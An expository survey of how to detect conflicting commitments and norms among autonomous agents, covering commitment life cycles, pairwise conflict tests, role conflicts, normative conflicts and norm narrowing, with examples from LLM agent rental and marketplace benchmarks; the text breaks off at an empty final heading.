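# Detecting conflicting commitments among many autonomous AI agents

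## What a commitment between agents is

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal and interacts with other agents. Agents working in a shared setting form a multiagent system. These agents often serve different people or companies, run different code and have no common controller, so they coordinate largely by making promises to each other. For example, a shop's agent promises to ship an order once the customer's agent pays. Researchers call such a promise a commitment, and since the early 1990s they have used commitments to describe and check what agents do together.

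An agent usually takes on commitments one at a time, in separate conversations, and each can look sound when the agent makes it but conflict with another. For example, a rental agent that serves two customers in parallel can promise both the same car for the same morning, and neither customer sees the other's conversation. We need to define what a commitment is, when it starts to bind and what ends it to determine whether the agents, or a service that watches them, can find such a conflict before a promise fails or a group of agents stalls.

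### One commitment from quote to delivery

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor is the agent that makes the promise, and the creditor is the agent that receives it. If the antecedent becomes true, the debtor must bring about the consequent. If a promise has no condition, the antecedent is "true". The promise need not involve money, and the creditor need not be the one who benefits. For example, if a shipper promises a shop that it will deliver a parcel to a customer, the shop is the creditor.

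Suppose a seller quotes a price to a buyer. The quote creates the commitment C(seller, buyer, pay, ship), which means that if the buyer pays, the seller will ship. *Tosca* (2017), a paper on tracking commitments through agents' messages, describes a similar purchase with deadlines. The buyer has ten units of time after the quote to pay, and the seller has five units after the payment to ship.

The quote creates a conditional commitment, so the seller does not have to ship anything yet. If no payment arrives within ten units, the commitment expires without being violated. A payment within that time detaches the commitment, which means it is no longer conditional and the seller now has to ship. The commitment is then active. (Telang and colleagues also call conditional commitments "active", and they call this later state "detached".) Shipping within five units discharges the commitment. If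 the seller has not shipped by that deadline, it has violated the commitment.

The seller can also end the commitment early by cancelling it, and the buyer can do so by releasing the seller from it. In the life cycle that Telang and colleagues define, cancelling before the payment terminates the commitment, while cancelling after the payment counts as a violation. A release ends the commitment without fault at either stage. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) adds two operations that transfer a commitment. The debtor can delegate it to a new debtor, and the creditor can assign it to a new creditor. Delegation matters for detecting conflicts because the new debtor may already have made other commitments.

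The definition does not fix the order of payment and shipping. The seller may ship before being paid, which immediately discharges the commitment. The buyer owes nothing under this commitment, because a commitment binds only one party. In an example from Telang and colleagues, a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 does not thereby commit the customer to buying one. A duty to pay requires a second commitment, C(buyer, seller, ship, pay).

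### Public commitments and private intentions

In older work on artificial intelligence (AI), "commitment" meant an agent's attachment to its own plan or belief. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, calls this a psychological commitment and distinguishes it from a social commitment, which one agent has towards another. Early researchers on multiagent systems hoped to build social commitments out of psychological ones, as sets of beliefs and intentions that the parties share. Singh rejects this, and so does Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the field and argued that relationships between agents do not reduce to the agents' internal states.

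Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to each of the 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It may sincerely expect enough people to stay away. Anyone who inferred the airline's commitments from its intentions would get the wrong list. They would also miss that the airline has committed to more than it can deliver, which is clear from the commitments themselves.

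There is also a technical objection. A mutual belief requires that each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. When messages can arrive at any time, as they do on the internet, no exchange of messages can create a new mutual belief. Commitments still arise in such settings. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the commitment stands even if neither believes that Bianca will deliver, and Alessia can complain if no camera comes.

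Because a commitment exists outside the agents, an outsider can judge whether it has been kept. If a friend promises a lift to the airport and does not turn up, he has violated his commitment, whatever he intended and however good his excuse. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, make this a design rule. An event counts towards the commitments between agents only if it is a message that an agent sent or received, or follows from such messages, so changes in an agent's beliefs do not count. An observer who has the messages can therefore work out which commitments hold without seeing any agent's code. However, two agents can keep their commitments confidential from everybody else, since by "public" Singh means only that a commitment involves more than one agent. This confidentiality is compatible with the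 definition, but it is a serious obstacle for a service meant to compare promises across a large group.

Singh and Castelfranchi disagree about when a commitment begins. Castelfranchi requires the creditor to accept it first, partly so that a threat cannot count as a commitment. Singh holds that the debtor's word is enough. For example, a shop's offer commits it as soon as the shop makes the offer, and a customer may say nothing for a while and then buy. Requiring acceptance would also leave the offer's status unsettled until the customer replied, although the shop could already be held to it. Singh's view seems more useful for detecting conflicts. The other agent can turn an offer into a binding duty at any moment, so a check should include offers as soon as they are made.

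### How messages get their meaning

A commitment protocol specifies which messages create, change or end which commitments. The standard example is a simplified version of NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents over the internet. The seller delivers the goods encrypted, then sends the key in the receipt after the buyer pays. The table gives the meanings of the protocol's messages from Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines*, rewritten in the notation above. "Accept" stands for the buyer's commitment to pay on getting the goods.

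| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | buyer | records the request and creates no commitment |
| Quote | seller | creates C(seller, buyer, accept, goods) and C(seller, buyer, pay, receipt) |
| Acceptance | buyer | creates C(buyer, seller, goods, pay) |
| Goods | seller | discharges the promise of goods, activates the buyer's promise to pay, and creates C(seller, buyer, pay, receipt) if there was no quote |
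| Payment order | buyer | discharges the promise to pay and activates the promise of a receipt |
| Receipt | seller | discharges the promise of a receipt |

A conventional protocol would list these six messages in order and treat any departure as an error. Yolum and Singh point to departures that make commercial sense. A seller may send an unrequested quote as advertising. A buyer who trusts the seller, or is in a hurry, may accept without asking the price. A seller may send the goods first, as software companies do with trial versions. The meanings in the table cover all of these cases without a new rule. In the last case, the delivery creates C(seller, buyer, pay, receipt). If the buyer likes the software and pays, the seller has to send the key, and no commitment remains open once the key arrives. A buyer who never pays has not broken a commitment, because the buyer never committed to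 paying.

An agent following a fixed sequence complies if it sends the right message at the right step, whereas an agent following a commitment protocol can take any route, provided it has discharged all its active commitments when the interaction ends. The interaction can end with an unanswered quote because the seller's promises are still conditional.

Yolum and Singh call the formal version a commitment machine. It consists of a set of meaningful states, a set of actions with their effects, and the set of states in which the interaction may end. The machine for NetBill has eight meaningful states, six actions and three final states. An agent derives each new state by logic, adding the effect of a message to whatever already holds, so nobody has to write down the transitions. For agents that cannot reason this way, Yolum and Singh give a procedure that compiles the machine into an ordinary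 finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and transitions. They prove that the compiled machine allows only runs that the original allows. In *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems*, Singh later judged these first formulations insufficiently general and rigorous, and extended them to protocols that never end.

Two conversations can follow the same sound protocol and still produce conflicting commitments. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, sketch a protocol for medical appointments. A physician who sends a patient a list of free slots, say 14:00 and 16:00, commits to confirming whichever slot the patient commits to. The protocol allows the physician to send the same list to a second patient. If both patients commit to 14:00, the physician has an active commitment to each of them, even though every message followed the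 protocol.

### Commitments and norms

Agents also have to follow rules they did not make for themselves. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission that applies to agents in a given setting. Singh grants that an active commitment resembles an obligation towards a particular agent, but he distinguishes the two. Agents can delegate, assign or release a commitment, and it belongs to an organisation, such as an online marketplace, which may punish the debtor for breaking it. Obligations carry a moral tone that commitments lack. The most important difference for tracing a conflict is that a commitment always originates in something its debtor communicated, whereas a designer or an authority can impose an obligation by decree.

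The border between commitments and prohibitions is not perfectly sharp. Yolum and Singh suggest treating a prohibition as a commitment, so that if a client forbids a merchant to send advertisements, the merchant becomes committed to not sending them. This is in tension with the principle that no agent can commit another, and they add that only roles with the proper authority should be able to do it. A promise to refrain also differs from a promise to ship a parcel, since no single act completes it. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) separately formalizes promises to keep a condition true over time. Such a promise can conflict with anything its debtor agrees to during the whole period.

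Agents can break both norms and commitments. Some systems block forbidden actions outright, which the literature calls regimentation, but this requires control over the agents. When agents have different owners, the only option left is to detect problems and attach consequences to them.

### Agents that promise in ordinary language

An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. Software around the model supplies a goal, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. The model responds with a message or a tool call, the software carries out any call and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Because the model reads and writes ordinary language, its promises are also in ordinary language. "I'll send it over once finance signs off" contains a full commitment,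 but the debtor and creditor are implicit and the meaning of "it" depends on an earlier message.

Designers can restore the structure by giving the messages between agents set effects. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this for LLM agents that hand work to one another. A proposal creates a record in the state "requested", which does not oblige the receiving agent to do the work. Only that agent's acceptance moves the record to "agreed" and binds it. The system's rules bar an agent from starting work that is still only requested and from reopening a commitment after its discharge. Each agent sees only the commitments to which it is a party, so it can compare its own promises with one another, but possibly no agent can see a conflict that runs through several of them.

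Without such a protocol, every later step in the life of a commitment is also loosely worded. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes a test environment in which an LLM agent in a workplace chat has promised someone an action once a certain condition holds. Later messages seem to call the action off, whether directly, by implication, or through a relayed remark, a statement of fact or a notice from a bot. In the longer episodes, which have 29 steps, the agent spends much of the time before the condition holds answering other people's questions. By the definition above, a colleague's remark that the action is no longer needed does not release the agent unless the colleague speaks for the creditor. A program that looks for conflicts must also judge releases correctly, or it will compare commitments from a wrong list.

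### When to check, and for what

Designers can search for conflicts before any agent runs. *Design time analysis of multiagent protocols* (Yolum, 2007) gives algorithms for a tool that compares every pair of commitments that can arise under a protocol's specification. The tool reports a pair if the two are incompatible and the protocol offers no way to cancel or release either. This check finds faults in the shared rules, but it cannot determine which commitments particular agents will make when they run. Agents following a rental protocol that passes the check may still promise the same car to two customers.

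The next chance to detect a conflict is just before an agent accepts a new promise, when the agent, or a service acting for it, can compare the promise with those already in force. If it finds a conflict, the agent only has to refuse. Conditional promises are the hard part. Telang and colleagues imagine two agents that each commit to paying a third agent a dollar in return for the only slice of cake. The third agent can give the slice to only one of them, so at most one of the promises to pay will become active. Flagging the pair as a conflict would be a false alarm, and many such alarms would make agents turn down harmless deals.

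Checking can also continue while the agents run. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, show how any observer, including a participant, can test the agents' behavior against a protocol. Every message carries a list of counters, one per agent, that show how far each agent had progressed as far as the sender knew. The observer uses the counters to work out which events came before which, then checks that record against the protocol's rules. The method doesn't need all messages to pass through a central point, but it assumes that agents do not forge the counters. It can show that an agent broke the protocol, but not that an agent will always comply, because one that behaved well in this run may behave badly in the next. Checking at this stage covers the commitments that agents have actually made, but it leaves less time to repair anything.

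At each of these moments, the search looks for three kinds of conflict. A contradiction is a pair of commitments or norms where an agent cannot fulfil one without violating the other, like the physician's two appointments at 14:00. Joint infeasibility occurs when agents cannot fulfil all the commitments in a set, even if they could fulfil any two of them, as with 101 tickets for 100 seats. A deadlock occurs when each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can proceed, as when a seller will ship only after payment and the buyer will pay only after delivery.

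## When two commitments contradict each other

*Detecting Conflicts in Commitments* (Günay and Yolum, 2011) describes a test that compares commitments in pairs, so it can find a contradiction as soon as both commitments exist. The test compares the promised conditions first, then the times at which they must be true, and finally the state of each commitment (conditional or active).

### Conditions that cannot hold together

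The test uses the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events. For example, the condition "Sally has Herbie", where Herbie is a car, becomes true when the rental agent hands over the car and stays true until another event ends it. Logicians call such a condition a fluent.

Two conditions conflict if they cannot both be true at the same moment. The event calculus cannot establish this by itself. A program treats "Sally has Herbie" and "Linus has Herbie" as two compatible statements, just like "Sally has Herbie" and "Herbie is red". Someone has to add a rule that "P1 has C" conflicts with "P2 has C" if P1 and P2 are different people and C is a car. Günay and Yolum assume that such rules already exist for the domain.

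### Adding the times

Promising two conflicting conditions does no harm if they apply at different times. The test therefore gives each consequent a first and a last moment, and one of two readings. The reading "at some moment" requires the condition to be true at least once in the interval, and "throughout" requires it to be true at every moment. Mallya, Yolum and Singh, in *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents* (2003), had already used both readings to study single commitments. For a pair of commitments, the two readings give three cases. The examples below count time in days and call the two intervals T1 to T2 and T3 to T4.

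If each consequent only has to hold at some moment in its interval, the two conflict only if both intervals are the same single day (T1 = T2 = T3 = T4). Suppose Charlie, the rental agent, promises the car Herbie to both Sally and Linus for day 1. He cannot keep both promises. If he instead promises each of them the car for some day from 1 to 2, he can give it to Sally on day 1 and to Linus on day 2.

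A promise to Sally that must hold at some moment between T1 and T2 conflicts with a promise to Linus that must hold throughout T3 to T4 if Linus's interval covers all of Sally's (T3 ≤ T1 and T2 ≤ T4). For example, if Charlie promises Sally the car on some day from day 1 to day 3 and promises it to Linus for every day from day 1 to day 5, no day is left for Sally. If her interval ran to day 6, she could have the car then.

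If both commitments must hold throughout their intervals, one shared day is enough for a conflict. If the first runs from T1 to T2 and the second from T3 to T4, they conflict when either T1 ≤ T3 ≤ T2 or T3 ≤ T1 ≤ T4. For example, if Sally is promised the car on days 1 to 5 and Linus is promised it on days 3 to 7, the promises conflict on days 3, 4 and 5.

These rules only compare pairs. If Charlie promises the car to three customers for one day each, either day 1 or day 2, every pair of promises passes the test even though he cannot keep all three.

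The rules also miss the problem Günay and Yolum use to introduce their paper. A merchant promises a customer delivery within the next day, while a courier has promised the merchant delivery in three to five days. The merchant will be late if it relies on this courier. But both promises have the same consequent, that the customer has the goods, and a condition does not conflict with itself. To find the problem, a program would also need to know that the merchant has no faster way to deliver.

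### From a possible conflict to a certain one

After finding two conflicting consequents, the test checks the state of the two commitments. If both are active, Günay and Yolum call the pair a commitment conflict, and at least one violation is certain. If at least one is still conditional, they call it a conditional conflict. The debtors can be the same agent or different agents, so the test would also catch two agents of the same rental firm who promise Herbie to different customers.

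In their main example, Charlie has only Herbie to rent out for the coming week. On day 1 he makes two offers:

- C(Charlie, Sally, Sally pays by day 3, Sally has Herbie throughout days 4 to 7)
- C(Charlie, Linus, Linus uses a promotional ticket by day 5, Linus has Herbie throughout days 6 and 7)

| Day | Event | Promise to Sally | Promise to Linus | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie makes both offers | conditional | conditional | conditional conflict |
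| 2 | Sally pays | active | conditional | conditional conflict |
| 3 | Charlie hands Herbie to Sally | active | conditional | conditional conflict |
| 4 | Linus uses his ticket | active | active | commitment conflict |
| 6 | Linus's rental should start, but Sally has the car | active | violated | the violation has happened |

Both are "throughout" promises and their intervals share days 6 and 7, so the test can report the possible conflict on day 1. The conflict becomes certain on day 4, when Linus uses his ticket. Someone who checked each promise separately would find nothing before day 6. This is because, as Mallya and colleagues showed for single commitments, an observer can detect the breach of a "throughout" promise no earlier than the first day of its interval, and the breach of an "at some moment" promise only on the last day. Comparing the two promises gives Charlie five days' warning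 of a possible violation and two days' notice of a certain one.

An antecedent can also require something either to happen at some point or to hold throughout an interval, which affects when a conflict becomes certain. Sally's promise becomes active as soon as she pays. If she instead had to leave a deposit with Charlie throughout days 1 to 3, the promise would become active only after day 3, and any conflict involving it would stay conditional until then.

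Charlie's best time to act is between day 2 and day 4. Once Sally has paid, he can still withdraw his offer to Linus without fault, because that offer is conditional. After Linus has used the ticket, Charlie needs one of his customers to release him. Günay and Yolum leave cancelling and releasing out of their simplified life cycle, so the violation they call certain on day 4 is certain only if neither customer releases him.

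### Why a conditional conflict is only a warning

The conflict disappears if Sally does not pay by day 3, because Charlie's offer to her then expires, or if Linus never uses his ticket. Charlie may even have good reason to leave both offers open, and would lose business if he treated every conditional conflict as a failure. Suppose each customer takes up an offer half the time, independently of the other. Having two offers open instead of one raises Charlie's chance of renting out the car from 1/2 to 3/4, but there is a 1/4 chance that both customers accept and he has to break a promise. If he withdraws the second offer as soon as a customer accepts the first, he keeps most of the benefit and breaks a promise only when the second customer accepts before he can act.

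Other researchers ignore conditional conflicts. *Coco* (Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, 2016), which describes a system for deciding which of several conflicting commitments an agent should keep, counts two commitments as conflicting only when both are active. The system therefore only has to handle conflicts that actually occur. But Charlie's conflict would not appear under this definition before day 4, when he can no longer withdraw the offer to Linus without fault. Including conditional conflicts gives an earlier warning, which seems worth the false alarms when the goal is to prevent violations.

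Günay and Yolum note that Singh proposed a stricter principle, under which an agent cannot commit to the opposite of something it has already committed to. Günay and Yolum instead allow such commitments and report them. This fits Charlie's position on day 4 better, because both customers have done what he asked and each can hold him to his commitment.

However, the 2011 test raises some avoidable alarms because it never checks whether both antecedents can come true together. If an auctioneer's agent promises the same painting to each of ten bidders if their bid is the highest, the test reports 45 conditional conflicts, none of which can become certain.

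### Conflicts between roles

In *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems* (2013), Günay and Yolum add the missing check. Two commitments now conflict only if their antecedents can hold together and their consequents are inconsistent, meaning that one consequent implies some statement and the other implies its negation. This definition leaves out the time intervals because it is meant to help designers check roles before any agent takes them on.

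A role here is a set of commitments that an agent makes by taking it on, together with the events that switch the role on and off. For example, a conference reviewer's role starts when paper submission closes and ends when the authors learn the results. It includes two commitments:

- C(reviewer, chair, the chair assigns a paper, the reviewer reviews it)
- C(reviewer, chair, an author is a colleague, the reviewer does not review the paper)

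The second is a prohibition written as a commitment. Nothing stops the chair from assigning a colleague's paper, so both antecedents can hold, and the consequents are direct opposites. Günay and Yolum call a role with such a pair incoherent, and they conjecture that an agent in an incoherent role cannot fulfil all its commitments. This is too strong, because a reviewer who never receives a colleague's paper can keep both. The conflict is again only a possible one, but here the designer can remove it permanently by making the antecedents more specific:

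- C(reviewer, chair, the chair assigns a paper and no author is a colleague, the reviewer reviews it)
- C(reviewer, chair, the chair assigns a paper and an author is a colleague, the reviewer does not review it)

Only one of these commitments can become active for any given paper. The repair works only if somebody can tell whether an author is a colleague. Under blind review, reviewers must not see the authors' names, so the chair would have to check this before assigning the paper.

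Making antecedents more specific does not always resolve a conflict. Suppose a designer also gives reviewers the job of assigning papers to reviewers, which requires seeing the authors' names. Reviewers may never see those names, so the designer has to move the job from the reviewer role to the chair.

The same conflict returns if one agent serves as both chair and reviewer. Each role is consistent on its own, but the agent would have to look at the names as chair and avoid them as reviewer. Günay and Yolum call two such roles mutually exclusive, meaning no agent should hold both at once.

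Other pairs of roles have conflicting commitments, but the same agent can still hold both. An author must not read other authors' submissions, while a reviewer has to read the ones the chair assigns. Conferences still let authors review, because the reviewer's commitment takes precedence for those papers. In the 2013 method, the designer records this as an override relation between the two commitments. Two roles are mutually exclusive only if at least one pair of conflicting commitments has no override.

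Ajmeri and colleagues developed a more flexible override, in which precedence depends on the situation. In their example, Bob is committed to being at work during working hours and to taking his daughter Alice to her doctor within three hours if she falls ill. When both commitments are active, caring for Alice takes precedence, and Bob does not violate his commitment to his employer by missing work. But if his wife Amy is free and Bob is not, her commitment to take Alice takes precedence over his, and he has to go to work. If the rules give neither of two conflicting commitments precedence, the system finds more than one acceptable set of commitments, so the designer can see that the rules do not resolve the conflict.

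An override determines which promise an agent should break, but it does not let the agent keep both, so Bob's employer still has nobody at work. An override also requires somebody with the authority to rank the creditors. Conference organisers have that authority, but in an open marketplace, where agents serve different owners, there may be nobody whose ranking both creditors accept.

### When nobody has written down the conflict

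All these checks rely on domain knowledge, in the form of stated facts about which conditions exclude each other. A program can detect from the wording alone that "reviews it" and "does not review it" are opposites. The conflict between the chair and reviewer roles is less obvious, because one commitment is to assign a reviewer and the other is not to see author information. A program can detect this conflict only if someone has recorded that assigning a reviewer means seeing author information.

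If that fact is missing, the test finds no conflict between the two roles. One agent may then take on both, and it will have to break a commitment when the first paper arrives. The test gives the same result for roles that are compatible, so the designer can't tell from the result whether a fact is missing.

This list can grow quickly. Ajmeri and colleagues needed seven statements for their system to detect Bob's one conflict. The most general is that nobody can be in two places at once, and a designer could reuse it for any two appointments. Most of the others connect Bob's commitments to places; for example, taking Alice to her doctor means being at the hospital.

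Some facts also don't fit the definition of conflicting conditions. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven LLM agents each ran a simulated camping equipment rental shop for 200 days. Returned equipment needs cleaning, so the shop cannot rent it out again the same day. If one customer returns the only tent on day 10 and another is due to collect it that day, the bookings clash, even though the two customers never have the tent at the same time. A rule that two people cannot have one tent at once would miss this clash. The designer can solve the problem by adding a cleaning day to the end of every booking, as Huang and colleagues did in their own checks.

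LLM agents may not reliably supply such facts themselves, even though they know a great deal about how the world works. The agents in this experiment did not reliably apply even the cleaning rule, which was in their instructions. Huang and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's new bookings the shop could supply, first allowing equipment to go out again on the day it was returned and then requiring a day for cleaning. For four of the models, the extra day lowered the share by 4.9 to 21.5 percentage points, which means many of their bookings left no time for cleaning. For the other three, it lowered the share by at most 3.7 points.

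An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash applied the cleaning rule correctly in earlier decisions, then abandoned it because of its own mistaken promise. It found that it had confirmed a pickup of three chairs for the same day that chairs were due back. It took the confirmation as evidence that the shop could reuse chairs on the day of their return, and it carried this conclusion over to the next day. When the customer came, the chairs were still in cleaning.

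LLM agents also make contradictory promises when the relevant facts are simple. The most profitable agent in the experiment, running on GPT 6.1 Sol, looked up an existing booking for its only long-running lantern and then accepted another for overlapping dates. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, where accepting an offer does not reserve the item. All five models in the study tried to promise one item to several buyers. They made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when the instructions added sales targets and deadlines.

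An ordinary program could have caught these conflicts. Once a conflicting promise had reached a buyer, Wang and colleagues could identify it from the marketplace's inventory and transaction records, without using a language model as a judge. In the rental experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a simple program that checked every booking against a calendar that included a day for cleaning. The program delivered 91.7% of the bookings that customers didn't cancel, a higher share than five of the seven LLM agents, but it served the fewest bookings.

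One rule covers most cases involving counted goods: an agent must not promise more units than it will have available at any time. Other conflicts depend on connections that no inventory records, such as the fact that assigning a reviewer means seeing author information. A designer has to think of such a connection before a program can check for it.

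## Conflicts between obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An agent may be unable to keep promises that are compatible with each other if a rule of the marketplace or its own company forbids something it has promised. Researchers have studied such clashes since the 1990s in normative multiagent systems, where explicit norms govern what agents do. They compare norms in pairs, much as Günay and Yolum compare commitments. But norms are usually more general than promises. A norm such as "warehouse managers must not deliver to clients in debt" covers many agents and many deliveries, so a program must first determine whether two norms ever apply to the same act.

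### Conflict and inconsistency

A conflict arises when one norm obliges an agent to do something and another prohibits the same act at the same time, so the agent violates a norm whatever it does. An inconsistency arises when one norm permits an act and another prohibits it. The agent can then avoid a violation by not using the permission. *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) takes this distinction from Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer. According to *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, one group of researchers swaps the two terms, and others call both cases conflicts.

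An inconsistency between a permission and a prohibition can become a conflict once an agent relies on the permission. Suppose one rule permits an agent to export a dataset and another forbids all exports. The agent can comply with both by exporting nothing. But if it promises the data to a customer and the customer pays, it has an active commitment to do something the second rule forbids. A program that looks for conflicts early should therefore report inconsistencies too, at least when an agent is about to make a promise that depends on the permission.

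### When two norms cover the same act

Gaertner and colleagues find conflicts by unification, a standard operation in automated theorem proving. Unification takes two expressions that contain variables and looks for values that make them identical. Logicians call such a set of values a substitution. Here is a simplified version of their example, with two norms for the same agent:

- obligation: deliver(copper, Place)
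- prohibition: deliver(Goods, harbour)

The capitalised words are variables. The agent must deliver copper to any place, and it must not deliver any goods to the harbour. The substitution Place = harbour, Goods = copper turns both expressions into deliver(copper, harbour), so the norms conflict over that act. If the prohibition were deliver(iron, harbour), no substitution would make the expressions identical, and the norms would be compatible. In the full version, each norm also specifies two agents, their roles and a time, all of which must match.

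Many norms also contain numerical limits. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give an example in which an agent has to place a sensor on a map grid. An obligation covers positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. A prohibition covers positions with X from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. Their test reports a conflict if three conditions hold:

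- The two norms unify, so they concern the same agent, role and kind of act.
- Some values satisfy the limits of both norms. Here these are the positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40.
- The periods in which the norms apply overlap.

However, an overlap does not always force the agent to violate a norm. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat an obligation as fulfilled if the agent performs one act within the obligation's limits. The agent could place the sensor at X = 20, Y = 10, which fulfils the obligation and lies outside the prohibition. A violation is certain only if the prohibition covers every position that would fulfil the obligation, or if the agent has to place a sensor at every position. This is the same difference as between "at some moment" and "throughout" in the test for commitments. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally require only some suitable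 value, but they read every variable as "all values" to keep the method simple. Their test can therefore raise false alarms about obligations that leave the agent a choice.

### Conflicts that depend on the domain

The conflicts described so far are direct, meaning a program can find them by comparing the norms themselves. It can find indirect conflicts only if it also knows how acts, roles or organisations are related.

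Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate this with a rescue operation. One norm requires a commander to evacuate stranded workers, and another forbids flying helicopters because the weather is bad. "Evacuate" and "fly" do not unify, but the program also has a statement that evacuating people from an area consists of gathering intelligence about it, flying a helicopter there and lifting the people out. The program therefore replaces the obligation to evacuate with an obligation for each of the three parts, and the obligation to fly conflicts with the ban. If a part has parts of its own, the program breaks it down in the same way.

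The method treats prohibitions the same way, which seems too strong. A ban on evacuating the workers would become a ban on gathering intelligence about the area, although an agent can gather intelligence without evacuating anyone.

Delegation can also create an indirect conflict. In another of their examples, a lieutenant must reconnoitre an area and delegates the task to a sergeant as an obligation to gather intelligence. The sergeant then delegates it to a soldier as an obligation to conduct interviews. A norm that forbids soldiers to conduct interviews would conflict with the lieutenant's obligation to reconnoitre, even though the two norms concern different people and different acts.

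Organisations also pass norms down to their parts and members. Santos and colleagues describe a program that applies a university's permission to issue calls for papers to its computing institute, then to the institute's professors, and then to one professor, John. If a separate norm forbids John from issuing one, the program has to follow this chain to find the inconsistency.

### What the 2017 survey found

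Santos and colleagues classify 28 papers on detecting conflicts between norms. All 28 describe methods that find direct conflicts, and 18 also cover some indirect ones. Roughly half the methods check the norms before the agents run, and the rest check them during the run.

The survey also compares 21 approaches by the kinds of conflict they address. Nineteen cover conflicts between an obligation and a prohibition on the same act, and 15 cover conflicts between a permission and a prohibition. Only seven cover conflicts between two obligations, the kind that matters most for promises. Charlie's promises to rent one car to two customers conflicted in this way, since no norm prohibited either rental.

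Santos and colleagues found no method in their survey that detects a conflict involving three or more norms at once. Every surveyed method that finds indirect conflicts relies on a designer to specify how acts and roles are related. Hardly any of the work considers the ethics of choosing which norm an agent should break. Most of the methods whose running time they could analyse are fast, but several papers omit parts of their algorithms, so Santos and colleagues could not confirm the stated running times.

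Some conflicts also depend on what happens at runtime. *Strategies for Resolving Normative Conflict That Depends on Execution Order* (Belchior, dos Santos and da Silva, 2018) addresses conflicts that a program can detect only by considering the order in which events occur.

### A payment that creates a forbidden duty

In the marketplace that Gaertner and colleagues describe, agents' actions can create a conflict that did not exist when they started. Trading consists of six activities: registration, negotiation, contract, payment, delivery and exit. Each activity has its own list of norms in force. Rules link the activities, so an act in one can add or remove norms in another.

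Jules, a client, has to pay £400 for 350 kg of copper. Rod receives the payment as the marketplace's accountant, and he also works as a warehouse manager in the delivery activity. A norm there prohibits Rod from delivering anything to Jules. Nothing conflicts yet, because the only obligation is for Jules to pay. The conflict then arises in four steps:

1. Jules pays, and the payment activity records it.
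2. A rule links payment to delivery: when a client makes a payment that it owed, the agent that received the money must deliver the goods. The program fills in the rule's variables with Jules, Rod, copper and 350 kg.
3. The program sends the delivery activity a new obligation for Rod to deliver 350 kg of copper to Jules.
4. The delivery activity compares this obligation with the norms it already has. The prohibition covers any goods in any quantity, so the two unify when the goods are copper and the quantity is 350 kg.

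Designers would prefer to rule out such a conflict before the marketplace opens, but Gaertner and colleagues argue that checking every sequence of actions the agents could take is intractable. Their procedure instead checks each norm when an activity is about to add it, and its next step depends on the kind of norm.

| New norm | What the procedure does |
|---|---|
| Permission | adds it without a check |
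| Prohibition of one exact act | discards it if an obligation in force requires that act, and otherwise adds it |
| Prohibition with variables | adds it, with an exception for each obligation it conflicts with |
| Obligation | adds it, deletes any conflicting prohibition of one exact act, and adds an exception to each conflicting prohibition with variables |

In Rod's case, the procedure adds the obligation and narrows the prohibition, so that he must not deliver anything to Jules except 350 kg of copper. He still may not deliver 400 kg of copper or any amount of iron. If the marketplace later removes the obligation, the procedure restores the full prohibition.

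A prohibition of one exact act has no variables to restrict, so the procedure deletes it instead of narrowing it. If the original norm had prohibited Rod only from delivering 350 kg of copper to Jules, the procedure would delete that norm when the new obligation was added. Removing the obligation later would not restore the norm, because the removal procedure that Gaertner and colleagues describe only updates exceptions. A designer who wants such prohibitions restored would have to keep a record of them.

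### What narrowing costs

To add a norm, the program compares it once with each norm in force in the same activity, so the work grows in proportion to their number. With 1,000 norms in the delivery activity, a new obligation needs at most 1,000 comparisons. The procedure stays fast because it stores each exception as a short note on the prohibition, but the program must also read these notes whenever it later checks whether the prohibition applies to an act.

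Narrowing can take far more computation if the program rewrites the norms themselves, as Vasconcelos and colleagues do for norms with numerical limits. In the sensor example, the obligation has four limits: X is at least 10 and at most 50, and Y is at least 5 and at most 45. To narrow the prohibition, the program copies it once for each limit and adds the opposite of that limit to the copy. Two of the copies are empty because the prohibition only covers Y from 15 to 40, which is never below 5 or above 45. The other two replace the original prohibition and cover the strips on either side of the obligation, where X is at least 5 but below 10, or above 50 but at most 60.

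When a new norm conflicts with many old ones, narrowing the new norm can produce a very large number of copies, because each copy may conflict with the next old norm and need copies of its own. With n old norms that have c limits each, the program can make cⁿ copies. Ten old norms with four limits each would give 4¹⁰ copies, more than a million. If the program instead keeps the new norm whole and narrows the ten old ones, it makes at most 40 copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely in practice, because a new norm will rarely conflict with every old one. They also suggest managing norms separately for each activity, as the marketplace does, so that each list stays short.

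### When narrowing changes what the author meant

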